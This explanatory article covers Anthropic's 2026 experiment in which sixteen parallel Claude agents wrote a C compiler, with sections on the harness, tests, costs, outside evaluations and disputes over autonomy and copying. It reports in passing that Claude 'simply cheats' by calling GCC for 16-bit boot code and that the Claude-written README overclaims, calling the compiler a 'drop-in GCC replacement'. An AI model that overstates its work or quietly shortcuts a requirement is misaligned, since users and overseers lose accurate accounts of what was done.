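# Claude's C Compiler: the 2026 experiment with sixteen parallel AI agents

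## How sixteen Claude agents were set to write a compiler

Claude's C Compiler (CCC) translates C programs into instructions for a processor. Sixteen copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in two weeks. Each copy worked as an agent, running commands and editing files in a loop until it judged a task done. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher on Anthropic's Safeguards team, set up the run and described it on 5 February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. By his account, the run cost just under $20,000 and produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines of Rust code that can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors.

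Carlini intended the project mainly as a benchmark, to find out what models can "just barely achieve today". He had already given it to earlier Claude models, which got less far. His brief asked for an optimising compiler, written from scratch, that relied on no other software, was compatible with GCC (the GNU Compiler Collection, which normally builds Linux) and could compile the Linux kernel. He also specified some of the design. For instance, he asked for an intermediate form of the program, between C and processor instructions, in which each variable receives a value exactly once. This "static single assignment" form makes it easier to run many optimising steps one after another. He let the agents decide how to build the compiler, and they had no internet access during the work.

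Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) described the agents as working under "minimal supervision". Carlini put most of his effort into building the scripts, tests and containers around them (the harness), and did not direct them task by task.

### What a compiler does, and why Linux is hard to compile

Take the C statement `total = price + tax;`. The compiler proper works out what kinds of value these are and writes assembly language, a readable list of processor steps: load the price, load the tax, add them, store the result. The assembler converts each line of that list into the exact bits that the processor expects. A large program consists of many source files, though, and the compiler handles them one at a time, so the code from one file will call functions whose place in memory nobody yet knows. The linker joins the pieces and fills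 in those addresses. (Before all this a preprocessor pastes shared definitions into each file.)

*CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026), a hands-on test of the compiler, describes the translation into assembly as the most approachable of these jobs for an AI and the linker as arguably the hardest. People usually call the whole chain "the compiler", but the distinction matters for CCC because GCC's assembler and linker did the last two steps in Carlini's demonstration video.

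The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and runs every other program. By harshanu.space's count, a standard build of Linux 6.9 for 64-bit x86 processors includes 2,844 C files. The kernel's dialect of C is a greater difficulty for a compiler than its size. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Programming Language*, the kernel is written in the GNU dialect, with many extensions that kernel code uses "as a matter of course", so a compiler that supports only the published C standard will fail on it.

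Clang, a C compiler from the LLVM project, had this problem for years. Edge (2011), in *LFCS*, reported on a talk by Bryce Lelbach, who with others had got a kernel built mostly with Clang working in late 2010. By then Clang accepted the great majority of GCC's extensions, but not variable-length arrays inside structures, which the kernel's firewall code used. Its assembler could not produce the 16-bit code that an x86 machine runs at startup, so the GNU assembler was used for that part. Some kernel code also made function calls from inside blocks of assembly. Clang did not detect those calls, so the code it generated failed to save registers (the processor's small, fast stores) that the called function could overwrite.

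In *Compiling the Linux kernel with LLVM tools*, Nick Desaulniers said the kernel was hard to compile with Clang because its code had "co-evolved" with GCC and its companion tools. Discussing Carlini's result on Hacker News as ndesaulniers, he said he had worked on the problem for nearly a decade at Google. The agents took two weeks, but their job was different. Developers had to adapt the kernel as well as Clang, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Building Linux with Clang/LLVM* now lists Android and the data centres of Google and Meta among the users of Clang-built kernels. The agents of 2026 therefore started from a kernel that already worked with a second compiler.

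### The loop, the repository and the locks

Claude Code, the Anthropic tool in which the agents ran, is normally used with a person present. On a long problem, the model does part of the work, then stops to ask a question or report its status. To keep it working, Carlini wrote a short shell script that runs Claude Code in an endless loop. Each pass starts a session with the same prompt and without the usual requests for permission, saves the output to a log file and waits for the session to finish. In the prompt, Carlini told the model to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of what it was doing, work out what to do next and carry on until the result was perfect. He mentions one case in which the loop ended, when an agent accidentally ran a command that killed every shell process in reach, including its own loop.

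Each agent had its own container, a sealed-off environment with its own files, which limits the damage a mistake can do. Every session began in a fresh container with no memory of earlier ones. An agent could pass on what it learned to the next session only through files, so Carlini instructed the agents to keep extensive README and progress files and update them often. An agent stuck on a bug would often leave a running list of failed approaches.

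The agents shared their code in a repository managed by git, a tool that keeps the history of a set of files and combines changes from several contributors. An agent copied the repository into its container and took a "lock" on a task by adding a small text file to the directory `current_tasks/`. For example, the file for the code that reads C's "if" statements was `parse_if_statement.txt`. When two agents claimed the same task, git accepted only one claim, and the other agent had to choose a different task. The agent with the lock did the work, merged in the changes other agents had finished meanwhile, pushed the result to the shared repository and removed the lock. Then the loop opened a new session. Merges conflicted frequently, and the agents resolved the conflicts themselves. The public repository, Anthropic's *CCC*, holds 3,982 commits (saved sets of changes), and its history shows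 the locks being added and removed.

No agent coordinated the others. Carlini gave the agents no way to communicate except through the repository and no procedure for setting larger goals, and each agent mostly took up what he calls the "next most obvious" problem. Because a lock protects only a file name, two agents that find the same bug but give the task different names will both try to fix it.

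Carlini divided some of the work himself. One agent merged duplicate code, because models often reimplement what a codebase already contains. A second worked on the speed of the compiler, and a third on the speed of the programs it produced. Another criticised the design from the standpoint of a Rust developer and restructured the code accordingly, and another maintained the documentation.

### Tests written for a model

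A loop like this makes progress only if the model can tell whether a change has helped. The agents have nobody to ask, so they work towards passing the tests, and Carlini warns that if a test is faulty, "Claude will solve the wrong problem". He gathered existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that build open-source packages and check the outcome, and designed new tests for the mistakes he saw the agents making. Each test in the public repository consists of a C program, its expected output and its expected exit code. A test run compiles the program with CCC, executes it and compares the results with the expected ones.

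The test harness reported results in a way that allowed for the model's weaknesses. A language model can take in a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and test output uses up some of it, so the harness printed a few lines at most and sent the rest to log files. Each error's log line included both the word ERROR and the reason, so a text search found them together. The harness also calculated summary figures in advance so the model didn't have to recompute them.

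Carlini writes that Claude also has no sense of time and, left alone, will spend hours running tests instead of making progress. By default the harness ran only a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run. With a changing sample, an agent could not have told whether it had just broken a test or the test had already been failing before it entered the sample. The samples differed between agents so that together they covered more of the tests. Carlini says that they covered all the files, but that must depend on the sample size and on how often the samples were redrawn. Sixteen independent samples of 10% would cover about 81% of the tests, and sixteen of 1% only about 15%.

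Near the end of the project, the agents began to break existing features nearly every time they added a new one. This damage is easy to miss when only a small sample of tests is run. Carlini responded with continuous integration, a system that tests every proposed change automatically, and with stricter rules to keep out commits that broke working code. He added it late because the problem appeared only when there was much more working code to break. New features and bug fixes still frequently broke things when he tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations.

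### Why the agents stalled on the kernel

Parallel work was easy while many of the test suite's hundreds of independent tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one. Once CCC passed 99% of the suite, each agent tried to get it to compile a different small open-source project, such as the database SQLite or the programming language Lua.

The agents could not divide the kernel this way because it is one program, and a fault that stops it early hides any later ones. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

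Carlini resolved the deadlock by using GCC as an oracle, a trusted program used to check another's results. A new harness compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with CCC, then linked them into one kernel. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files CCC had compiled. If it broke, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again.

An invented example shows the search at work. Suppose that CCC compiles 142 of the 2,844 files, about 5%, and GCC the other 2,702, and that the kernel fails to boot. An all-GCC kernel boots, so the trouble lies somewhere in the 142. The harness hands 71 of them back to GCC and rebuilds. If the kernel still fails, the faulty file is among the 71 that CCC kept; if it boots, the faulty file is among those that went back. Further builds cut the suspects to at most 36, 18, 9, 5, 3, 2 and finally 1. About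 eight builds after the first failure, the agent knows which file to study. (The 5% share and the strict halving belong to the example. Carlini gives neither a percentage nor an exact search rule.)

Halving alone would not have helped much, since all sixteen agents could have narrowed their search to the same bug. The random draw separated them because, with shares of 5%, any particular faulty file goes to fewer than one of the sixteen agents on average. Most agents therefore find different bugs and can fix them at the same time. However, the test misses any faults in CCC's files that booting the kernel doesn't trigger.

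Even after CCC could handle every file in this way, some pairs of files failed when CCC compiled both, though either file worked when GCC compiled the other. Carlini does not say why, but one possible cause is overflow of the stack, the small, fixed amount of working memory that kernel code runs with. If CCC's versions of two functions each use more of it than GCC's, either one might fit alongside GCC's version of the other, but the stack could overflow when both come from CCC and one calls the other. Halving the set of files cannot find such a pair once the two files fall into different halves, because both halves then pass.

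Delta debugging handles this case. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, give the procedure. It starts with two halves, and if neither fails, it cuts the set into smaller parts and tests each part and also each complement, meaning everything except that part. Say that CCC compiles eight files and that files 3 and 6 clash:

- Files 1–4 pass and so do files 5–8, so the search moves to quarters.
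- Each quarter passes on its own, but the set without files 1 and 2 still fails. Those two files are innocent, and the search continues with files 3–8.
- The set without files 7 and 8 fails too, which leaves files 3–6.
- Single files all pass, but the failure survives the removal of file 4 and then of file 5. Only 3 and 6 remain, and taking away either one makes the kernel work.

The procedure guarantees that removing any single file from the final set makes the failure disappear. It does not guarantee the smallest possible set, since finding that could require testing every combination. For *n* suspect files it needs about log₂ *n* tests at best and *n*² + 3*n* at worst, or between about eight and 20,590 kernel builds for 142 files. Real cases fall in between. Cleve and Zeller isolated one harmful change among 8,721 in the source of the GNU debugger with 470 tests, and with 97 after grouping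 the changes by function. Carlini writes only of "delta debugging techniques", so his harness may have used a different version.

### Tokens and cost

Carlini reports that the project used nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and cost just under $20,000. The average session cost about $10 and used about 1 million input tokens and 70,000 output tokens. If all sixteen agents ran nonstop for the full two weeks, the average session lasted a little under three hours. Each line of the finished compiler cost about 20 cents and took about 1,400 output tokens. Most of those tokens must have gone to reasoning, commands and code that later sessions replaced.

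At the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those list prices, the input would cost $10,000 and the output $3,500. The total of $13,500 is about $6,500 less than Carlini's figure.

Long prompts could account for the difference. For prompts over 200,000 tokens, the rates rose to $10 and $37.50. Anthropic dropped this surcharge only later, as it announced in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. The whole run would have cost $25,250 at the higher rates, so the bill would reach $20,000 if a little over half of the tokens were charged at those rates.

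Caching could also account for the gap. An agent sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step, and a cache saves the model from processing the unchanged part again. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, reading from the cache costs $0.50 per million tokens for Opus 4.6, and the usage field "input_tokens" excludes cached tokens. If Carlini took his 2 billion from that field, another 13 billion tokens of cache reads, or 6.5 million per session, would fill the gap. As a rough check, if the model wrote 500 tokens at each step, a session had 140 steps and each step reread about 46,000 tokens, which is a plausible length for a working conversation. Caching looks like the better explanation, but Carlini gives no breakdown, and both effects may have played a part. If his 2 billion already includes the cache reads, caching makes the gap wider.

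Carlini calls the run extremely expensive next to a Claude subscription, but a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself, "let alone an entire team". The second comparison is between the cost of tokens and the cost of labour, but the $20,000 token bill excludes his own labour. He doesn't say how many hours he spent on the harness, the tests, the kernel oracle and watching for mistakes. The $20,000 also excludes the cost of training Opus 4.6 and of his attempts with earlier models, from which he may have learned what a harness for this task needs. The agents checked their work against existing test suites and GCC, which were free, although GCC alone took other people almost four decades to develop.

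## Whether the compiler works

"The compiler works" could mean that CCC accepts real source code, that the programs it produces behave correctly, that those programs run fast, or that CCC can replace GCC. Anthropic's claims mostly concern the first two. Carlini reported that CCC could build a bootable Linux for x86, ARM and RISC-V, and could compile the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis, the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's own "torture" tests, and could compile and run the game Doom. But he wrote that CCC's output, even with every optimisation on, was less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off, and that CCC could not yet replace a real compiler.

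The April 2026 version of Anthropic's README for the repository has a longer list. According to it, Postgres passes all 237 of its regression tests when compiled with CCC, and more than 150 other projects build successfully. Tests by outsiders are stronger evidence, because Claude wrote all of the README except one paragraph, in which a human warns that the documentation may contain false claims and that none of the code "has been validated for correctness".

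Those tests may not all have used the same version of the compiler, because Carlini had Claude keep changing the code after his 5 February post. Most testers give a date, but none names the commit. The compiler's version number can't be used to tell versions apart, because CCC always reports itself as GCC 14.2.0 to satisfy build scripts.

### Accepting source code

Within hours of the release, a user opened issue number 1 on the repository, "Hello world does not compile", about the README's own example, a program that prints a greeting. According to harshanu.space, CCC failed to compile it on fresh installations of Fedora and Ubuntu because it could not find `stddef.h` and `stdarg.h`, two header files, which contain shared definitions. Most header files come with the system's C library, but these two come with the compiler, and CCC didn't search the right folders for them.

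The fault did not affect every machine. On 12 February, *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) compiled programs that use `stdarg.h` on Google's Cloud Shell with no special settings. But the April commands in *Benchmarks* (2026), the results page for LCCC, a modified version of CCC, still specified the location of GCC's header files manually.

On 8 February harshanu.space reported a much bigger test, an attempt to build the Linux 6.9 kernel for 64-bit x86. CCC compiled all 2,844 C files with 96 warnings and no errors, which is impressive given how long the kernel's GNU extensions kept Clang from compiling it. The linker then failed with 40,784 errors, so the build didn't produce a bootable kernel.

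Some of the linking errors involved the table of places where the running kernel can switch a feature on or off by rewriting its own instructions. The rest involved the table of functions that loadable modules may call. In both cases CCC had produced faulty entries, so the linker looked for symbols that did not exist.

This doesn't refute Carlini's claim, because his demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker. He described CCC's own as "still somewhat buggy". The February tester used GCC for the 16-bit boot code and the kernel's hand-written assembly files, but used CCC's assembler for everything that CCC compiled. The kernel creates both tables with short pieces of assembly inside its C files, so CCC's assembler is the most likely cause. Repeating the build with GCC's assembler, which the repository offers as an option, would test this. The README's list of projects that work with CCC's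 own assembler and linker does not include the kernel.

On x86, CCC relies on GCC for the 16-bit boot code, which Linux limits to 32 KB. CCC can produce correct 16-bit code, but only by adding prefix bytes to instructions meant for a 32-bit processor, and the result exceeds 60 KB. Carlini tried hard to get Opus 4.6 to write a proper 16-bit code generator but failed. He says Claude "simply cheats here" by calling GCC. ARM and RISC-V have no 16-bit boot stage.

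Anthropic claims that CCC can build a bootable kernel for all three architectures, but nobody outside the company appears to have published a CCC-built kernel that boots on any of them. In the Hacker News discussion *Claude's C Compiler vs. GCC*, the commenter DSMan195276 pointed out that the repository showed a boot only for RISC-V.

### Correct behaviour

A compiler can accept a file and still translate it wrongly. CCC did well on small programs. Its programs gave the right results in all the areas covered by *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*: the layout of data in memory, special floating-point values, calls through pointers, functions with a variable number of arguments, and features from the 2011 C standard. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran used CCC to compile a simulator of Turing machines (simple imaginary computers) and got output identical to GCC's after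 47,176,871 simulated steps.

These programs resemble the tests that the agents had spent two weeks trying to pass. Fuzzing is a harsher check because it uses random programs that neither Claude nor Carlini had seen. In early results reported in a GitHub issue, CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from the fuzzer Csmith and 5 of 101 from another fuzzer, YARPGen. The results interested John Regehr (2026), a computer scientist whose research group built both fuzzers.

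YARPGen works out in advance what each of its programs should print. Csmith can't do this, so a tester compiles each program two ways, for example with two compilers, and looks for a difference in behaviour. Regehr began with YARPGen. Each time CCC got a program wrong, he used C-Vise to cut it down to a few lines that still triggered the bug. He then gave those lines to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked it to fix the bug and add a test.

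One of the shortened programs sets an unsigned 32-bit variable `a` to 3357492005 and computes `b = a / (long)3`. A `long` has 64 bits on the 64-bit system Regehr tested, so C widens `a` to 64 bits before dividing. C drops the fraction from the quotient, which leaves 1119164001. The program then takes the exclusive-or of `b` and zero, which doesn't change the value, so it should print 1119164001. The version compiled by CCC printed a different number, which Regehr doesn't give.

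One of the bugs he later found would explain the failure. Division is slow, so compilers often replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication. To divide by 3, a compiler can multiply by 1,431,655,766, which is just over a third of 2³², and discard the last 32 bits of the product. The method is exact for positive numbers up to 2,147,483,647, the largest that a signed 32-bit variable can hold. CCC had a fast path for signed 32-bit numbers and wrongly used it for larger unsigned ones. If the fast path used this standard multiplier, the slight excess would add about 0.52 to the quotient, enough to raise the answer to 1119164002.

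Regehr found eleven bugs. According to Codex's summaries, ten came from confusing signed with unsigned numbers or one integer width with another. In the eleventh, CCC merged a comparison with a later jump even when the value being tested had changed in between. Regehr considers most of them the mistakes of someone who writes a C compiler without reading the standard carefully. He doesn't think his group ever found a bug like these in GCC, and it found only one or two in Clang, which the group began testing when Clang was very new.

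After the eleven fixes, Regehr left YARPGen running overnight. It found no miscompilations in around 200,000 tests, and neither did a similar run with Csmith. If the tests were independent, this result implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 67,000 such programs would fail. The earlier failure rates were 1 in 7 for Csmith and 1 in 20 for YARPGen.

CCC's basic design seems to handle C beyond its original tests, at least for the kinds of program that the two fuzzers generate. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the design would be too specialised to those tests to handle C in general, but eleven repairs would not have fixed a compiler like that. Codex made the repairs guided only by the shortened programs and two good compilers for reference. It went badly wrong once, when Regehr gave it a faulty test case, and he threw that work away.

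However, the clean runs came from Regehr's repaired copy, and the compiler that the sixteen agents wrote had all eleven bugs. Regehr also has no doubt that more bugs remain in areas the fuzzers can't reach. Programs with several threads are one such area. C's `_Atomic` keyword marks variables that threads can safely change at the same time, but according to the README, CCC accepts the keyword and then treats the variable as an ordinary one. If two threads each add 1 to a shared counter at the same moment, one of the additions can be lost.

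### Speed

Programs compiled with CCC run slowly mainly because CCC makes poor use of registers. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* gives the example of a function that adds two integers. Both arrive in registers, and GCC at its highest optimisation level needs one instruction to add them and one to return. CCC copies both numbers to memory and loads them back before adding. Selecting a different optimisation level makes no difference, because CCC runs the same optimisation steps at every level. In a test published on harshanu.space, CCC produced byte-identical files for SQLite at two different levels.

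The slowdown varies widely between programs. Gnanasekaran's simulator took 0.38 seconds with CCC, 0.14 with optimised GCC and 0.42 with unoptimised GCC, so Carlini's caveat about unoptimised GCC doesn't hold for every program. It did hold for a small test by harshanu.space that had 32 variables in use at once, more than an x86 processor's general-purpose registers can hold. CCC's version of that test took 4.2 times as long as unoptimised GCC's and almost 42 times as long as optimised GCC's.

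The broadest measurements come from Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satire in the style of a revolutionary pamphlet that readers took for an April Fools' joke, though its benchmarks are real. The author compiled the eight programs in the SPEC CPU2017 suite that use only C, and ran them on current processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. Switching from GCC to CCC reduced performance by more than 70% on average, so a task took over three times as long. In the best case, the loss was just under 35%. Some programs executed more than ten times as many instructions, but the Intel and AMD chips offset part of the slowdown because they are very good at bypassing unnecessary trips through memory. The tests also exposed a correctness failure. One of the eight programs is a version of GCC itself, and CCC's build of it crashed every time on the Arm chip and completed only some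 of its runs on the other two.

The best-known speed result for CCC looks odd next to these figures. An 8 February test on harshanu.space timed 42 SQLite operations on tables of 100,000 and 10,000 rows. The unoptimised GCC build finished in 10.3 seconds. The CCC build took 2 hours and 6 minutes, or 737 times as long, though its results were correct according to the site.

One query took up 98% of that time. It selects the rows of the large table whose value does not appear in the small one, and it took 7,432 seconds with CCC, about 158,000 times as long as the 0.047 seconds with GCC. The other 41 operations together took roughly two minutes, perhaps 12 times as long as with GCC.

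harshanu.space's explanation starts from a billion passes through SQLite's main function, one for each pairing of a row in the large table with a row in the small one. Poor use of registers makes each pass about 4 times slower, and the larger program overflows the processor's cache, which costs another factor of 2 or 3. Over a billion passes, the argument goes, these penalties compound to 158,000. They don't. If every step takes 8 to 12 times as long, the whole job takes 8 to 12 times as long, whether it has ten steps or a billion.

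GCC's time also rules out the explanation. Even at 5 GHz, a processor core completes only 235 million clock cycles in 0.047 seconds, so GCC's build cannot have made a billion passes. SQLite normally stores the results of such a subquery in a temporary index and looks up each row of the large table there. That would take 100,000 lookups at about half a microsecond each, which fits GCC's time well. CCC's build spent 74 milliseconds on each row, long enough to read the entire small table every time.

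The two builds were therefore probably not doing the same work. In unchar1's thread, the commenter teraflop drew the same conclusion, suspected a miscompilation, and noticed that the test script seemed to check only that SQLite didn't crash, not that its answers were correct. The answers may still have been right. SQLite chooses between ways of running a query by estimating how much work each would take, and if the estimating code was miscompiled, SQLite could choose a very slow method that still gives the correct result. SQLite's own tests, which CCC's build passes according to the README, could miss a fault like that.

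Nobody seems to have published a diagnosis. SQLite can print the plan it has chosen for a query, so comparing the two builds' plans would be a good start. The developer of LCCC got SQLite 3.45 to run correctly with all optimisations on, after fixing more than 36 bugs. Some of those bugs may have been in code that LCCC added, so they don't show what went wrong in February.

### Replacing GCC

Carlini said that CCC could not replace GCC in general, but Claude calls it a "drop-in GCC replacement" in the README. CCC accepts GCC's command-line options, and many build scripts will run with it unchanged. But it silently ignores options it doesn't recognise, so a developer who asks for a safety check that CCC lacks will get a program without the check.

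CCC also often fails to report mistakes in source code. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* tested both compilers on six deliberately broken programs. GCC flagged all six. CCC flagged a missing semicolon and an undeclared variable, but compiled the other four without reporting a problem. One stored text in an integer variable, one passed three arguments to a function that takes two, one left out a function's return type, and one defined the same variable twice with different values. This slightly weakens the kernel result, since an error count of zero is weaker evidence when the compiler misses so many errors.

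The resulting bugs would also be hard to find. In CCC's build of SQLite, harshanu.space found no names for internal functions, and a debugger could not reconstruct which function had called which. Regehr thinks a great many programmers could not write a compiler this capable in six months, but he says CCC "isn't even a useful prototype" for people who work on production compilers.

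## How much of the work was the agents' own

Carlini describes CCC as a from-scratch, clean-room implementation that the agents wrote without active human intervention. "Autonomous" can mean that no human wrote the code, that no human steered the agents, or that no human built the tests used to check their work. "From scratch" can mean that the agents had no internet access, that the compiler uses no outside libraries, or that whoever wrote it had no prior knowledge of other compilers.

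Anthropic says that no human wrote the code and that the agents worked offline. Anyone can check in the source that CCC depends only on Rust's standard library. But Carlini steered the agents lightly and supplied most of the means of checking their work. Claude also knew a great deal about existing compilers.

### Code, steering and tests

According to the one human-written paragraph in Anthropic's README, Claude wrote all the code, while the human wrote test cases but never worked with Claude interactively to debug or to comment on code quality. The style of the code fits this account. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a review by someone who has developed several industrial compilers, describes chains of function calls in which the last function merely assigns a value, and notes that human compiler writers hardly ever write code like that.

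How much Carlini steered the agents is harder to judge, because Anthropic has not released the prompts. He asked for static single assignment form and a design that could support several kinds of processor, but says he gave no detail on how to achieve them. Shape of Code guesses that the prompts specified the interfaces between the compiler's stages in detail, and says the README files in the 32 source directories, averaging 560 lines each, look like edited prompts. A simpler explanation is that Carlini told the agents to keep extensive READMEs for later sessions. His loop read its instructions from `AGENT_PROMPT.md`, and publishing that file would probably settle most of these questions.

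*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a later project in which one expert directed parallel agents for about six weeks while they moved a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness from one proof language, Rocq, to another, Lean. Of the 1,071 human interactions it counted, 88.8% concerned workflow and coordination, and only three gave technical direction. Carlini gives no such count, but he says most of his effort also went into the environment the agents worked in.

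Carlini came up with both the GCC oracle and continuous integration, and help of that kind can still decide whether a project succeeds. On Hacker News, the commenter tantalor asked why Claude had not realised by itself that it needed continuous integration. The question is fair, since the agents could write their own scripts.

Carlini also supplied the test suites, the build checks and the later tests. The commenter andrewshawcare saw them as a way to steer Claude to a well-defined solution. Another, 9rx, thought that writing all those tests from scratch could take a good part of a career. A participant in a different Hacker News discussion replied that the harness was a simple hack with very little specific to compilers. That is true of the loop and the locks, but the tests and the oracle were available only because people had been writing and testing C compilers for decades.

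### What the commit history shows

Pushpendre Rastogi reconstructed the project's development from its public commit history. CCC passed 95% of its tests within a day. The rest of the work came in phases, when the agents received new goals and Carlini or a script cleared the old task lists. The agents thus chose their own tasks, but apparently not the larger goals.

Waldek Hebisch (2026), in *Re: Analysis on Anthropic's LLM generated C compiler*, a post to the newsgroup comp.compilers, puts the first version at about 4,073 lines. He inferred from an earlier commit that the initial task was to compile a program that did little more than print a number, and that Claude had therefore already gone beyond what it was asked. Chris Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, a review that reproduces Rastogi's timeline, says the first major commit established the basic architecture all at once.

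Rastogi also re-created the experiment on a small scale. One agent passed 16 tests in 9 minutes, while two agents working together took 20 minutes, or 40 minutes of agent time. He concluded that progress depends on how many independent tasks the tests provide. If most tests depend on the same unfinished piece of code, a second agent has no separate work to do, and merging its changes takes time.

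Two short runs can't establish this. There was one run of each kind, so chance could explain the difference, and a project with 16 tests is weak evidence of how sixteen agents work over two weeks. The kernel stall, which ended once the oracle gave the agents different bugs to fix, is better evidence for the same conclusion.

Rastogi counted about 200,000 lines of code, twice Anthropic's figure, most likely because the two counts include different things. Shape of Code gives both 106,000 lines of source and 351 files averaging 531 lines, which would make about 186,000. The smaller figure probably leaves out comments and blank lines. Adding about 18,000 lines of READMEs to the larger figure gives 204,000, close to Rastogi's count. Later commits could also account for some of the difference.

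### Lattner's review

Lattner started both the LLVM project and Clang, so he was reviewing a compiler that resembled his own work. He calls CCC a competent textbook implementation, the kind of system a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, and finds that remarkable. He was most impressed that the agents kept one architecture coherent across many subsystems, whereas earlier AI tools had mainly written single functions and short scripts.

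Lattner describes the design as "LLVM-like", and CCC shares several terms with LLVM. Its intermediate form has an instruction called GetElementPtr, which works out the address of part of a larger piece of data, such as a field in a structure. Each block of instructions ends in a "terminator", such as a jump or a return. A step called Mem2Reg takes variables out of memory and turns them into values that are each assigned only once. The design documents also show detailed knowledge of LLVM and GCC, and Lattner concludes that Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust".

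He makes this strong claim without comparing any passage of CCC with its supposed original. On Hacker News, pertymcpert, who claimed familiarity with both GCC and LLVM, thought CCC resembled LLVM in little more than some borrowed names and that the rest was common sense. Carlini also narrowed the choice of design by asking for single assignment. A single-assignment compiler that first puts variables in memory needs something like Mem2Reg, though it needn't use that name. The names are good evidence that Claude knew LLVM, but much weaker evidence that it translated LLVM's code.

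Lattner thinks CCC's flaws come from working towards the tests instead of building general abstractions. Lattner's list has three entries:

- The code generator is a "toy" and poorly organised, and the optimiser rereads assembly text when it should use an intermediate form. (The README lists 15 optimisation steps that do use one, so this criticism must apply to the later clean-up of the assembly.)
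- The parser, which works out the structure of the source code, recovers badly from errors and gets some corner cases wrong.
- CCC appears not to read the system's header files, which are messier than ordinary code, and has the definitions its tests need built in.

He considers the header problem the most serious and takes it as a sign that CCC won't generalise well beyond its tests. But he seems to be mistaken about the headers. A user on the discussion site Tildes noted that the system header `stdio.h` includes `stddef.h`, the missing file that stopped CCC on some machines, so CCC must have been reading `stdio.h` when it failed. Regehr's fuzzing runs, which were clean after eleven repairs, also count against such a pessimistic forecast.

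Other evidence better supports his broader point about the tests. CCC contains code for common subexpression elimination, which computes a repeated expression once and reuses the result. Shape of Code examined the machine code from a few small programs and found that CCC had not applied this optimisation. Tests that compare only a program's output and exit code can't catch this, because both are the same with or without the optimisation.

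Lattner says of the compiler, "I see nothing novel in this implementation." He distinguishes implementing known abstractions from inventing new ones, and credits progress in compilers to inventions such as new intermediate forms. However, Carlini had asked for a compiler compatible with GCC, and nothing in his published brief called for a new idea. Hebisch would not have expected originality in the early design, because there are only so many sensible ways to organise a compiler.

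### Whether "clean-room" is the right word

Carlini uses "clean-room" to mean that Claude had no internet access while it worked. The usual meaning is stricter. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with two teams. One studies the existing program and writes a specification, and the other writes new code from it without ever reading the original source. The best-known case is Compaq's 1982 copy of the BIOS, the startup software of IBM's personal computer, according to *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation of code?* (Willison, 2026).

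CCC almost certainly fails this test because of Claude's training, which Lattner thinks clearly included LLVM and GCC. A Tildes user compared the set-up to letting engineers read compiler source for a few months and then locking them in a room without internet to write a compiler. Some critics also objected to the GCC oracle, but that objection is weaker because clean-room rules traditionally allow a developer to study the original program's output, as the commenter Calavar pointed out on Hacker News.

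A more specific charge came from a Hacker News commenter, who cited a file in the repository as evidence that the agents' working directory held the source code of the C compilers SDCC, PCC, chibicc and cproc, and of GNU binutils, which includes an assembler and a linker. These were there as test material for CCC to compile. The README makes this plausible, since it lists TCC, another C compiler, among the programs that CCC builds successfully. The same commenter found about 30 edge cases in which CCC behaves like chibicc, and thought it hard to believe that chibicc had no influence.

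The agents' access to open-source code does not prove that they copied it. By Carlini's account, they turned to open-source projects after passing 99% of the test suite, when the basic design already existed. If so, those projects could have influenced later fixes, the assembler and the linker, but are unlikely to have shaped the architecture. The 30 edge cases in which CCC resembles chibicc also need to be checked against other small compilers, because the resemblance is strong evidence of copying only if those compilers behave differently. Another participant suggested that Anthropic release logs of the files the agents opened. Carlini's loop saved the output of every session, so the company may have at least part of that record.

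Lattner also mentions reports that some of CCC's standard headers and utility code strongly resemble existing ones, but does not identify the files. Some likeness is unavoidable, because the repository's headers for special x86 and ARM processor instructions have to use established names and arguments or existing programs won't compile. Shared comments or mistakes would be stronger evidence of copying. Shape of Code at first assumed that the compiler must be stitched together from existing ones, but searched for a selection of its comments and found no matches elsewhere.

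Hebisch was not persuaded by that search, because renaming variables and rearranging control structures can disguise borrowed code. Moumoula and colleagues have since tested whether a low similarity score is good evidence that code was written independently. They gave agents the full source of six Python projects and asked for ground-up rewrites. Of 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and layout. Shared details were not reliable evidence of copying either. The rewrites kept 48% of the originals' distinctive details, such as unusual text strings and settings, but programs that the researchers had written independently for the same tasks often contained as many. The study compared only Python with Python, and a translation from C or C++ into Rust would leave even less text to match.

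Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and writes as antirez, argued against the idea that Claude was reproducing memorised programs. He reasoned that an assembler is mechanical, so it should have been easy if Claude were simply unpacking stored programs, yet it was one of the weakest parts of CCC. The argument is suggestive, but Carlini says the agents started the assembler and linker last, so lack of time could also explain the faults in both.

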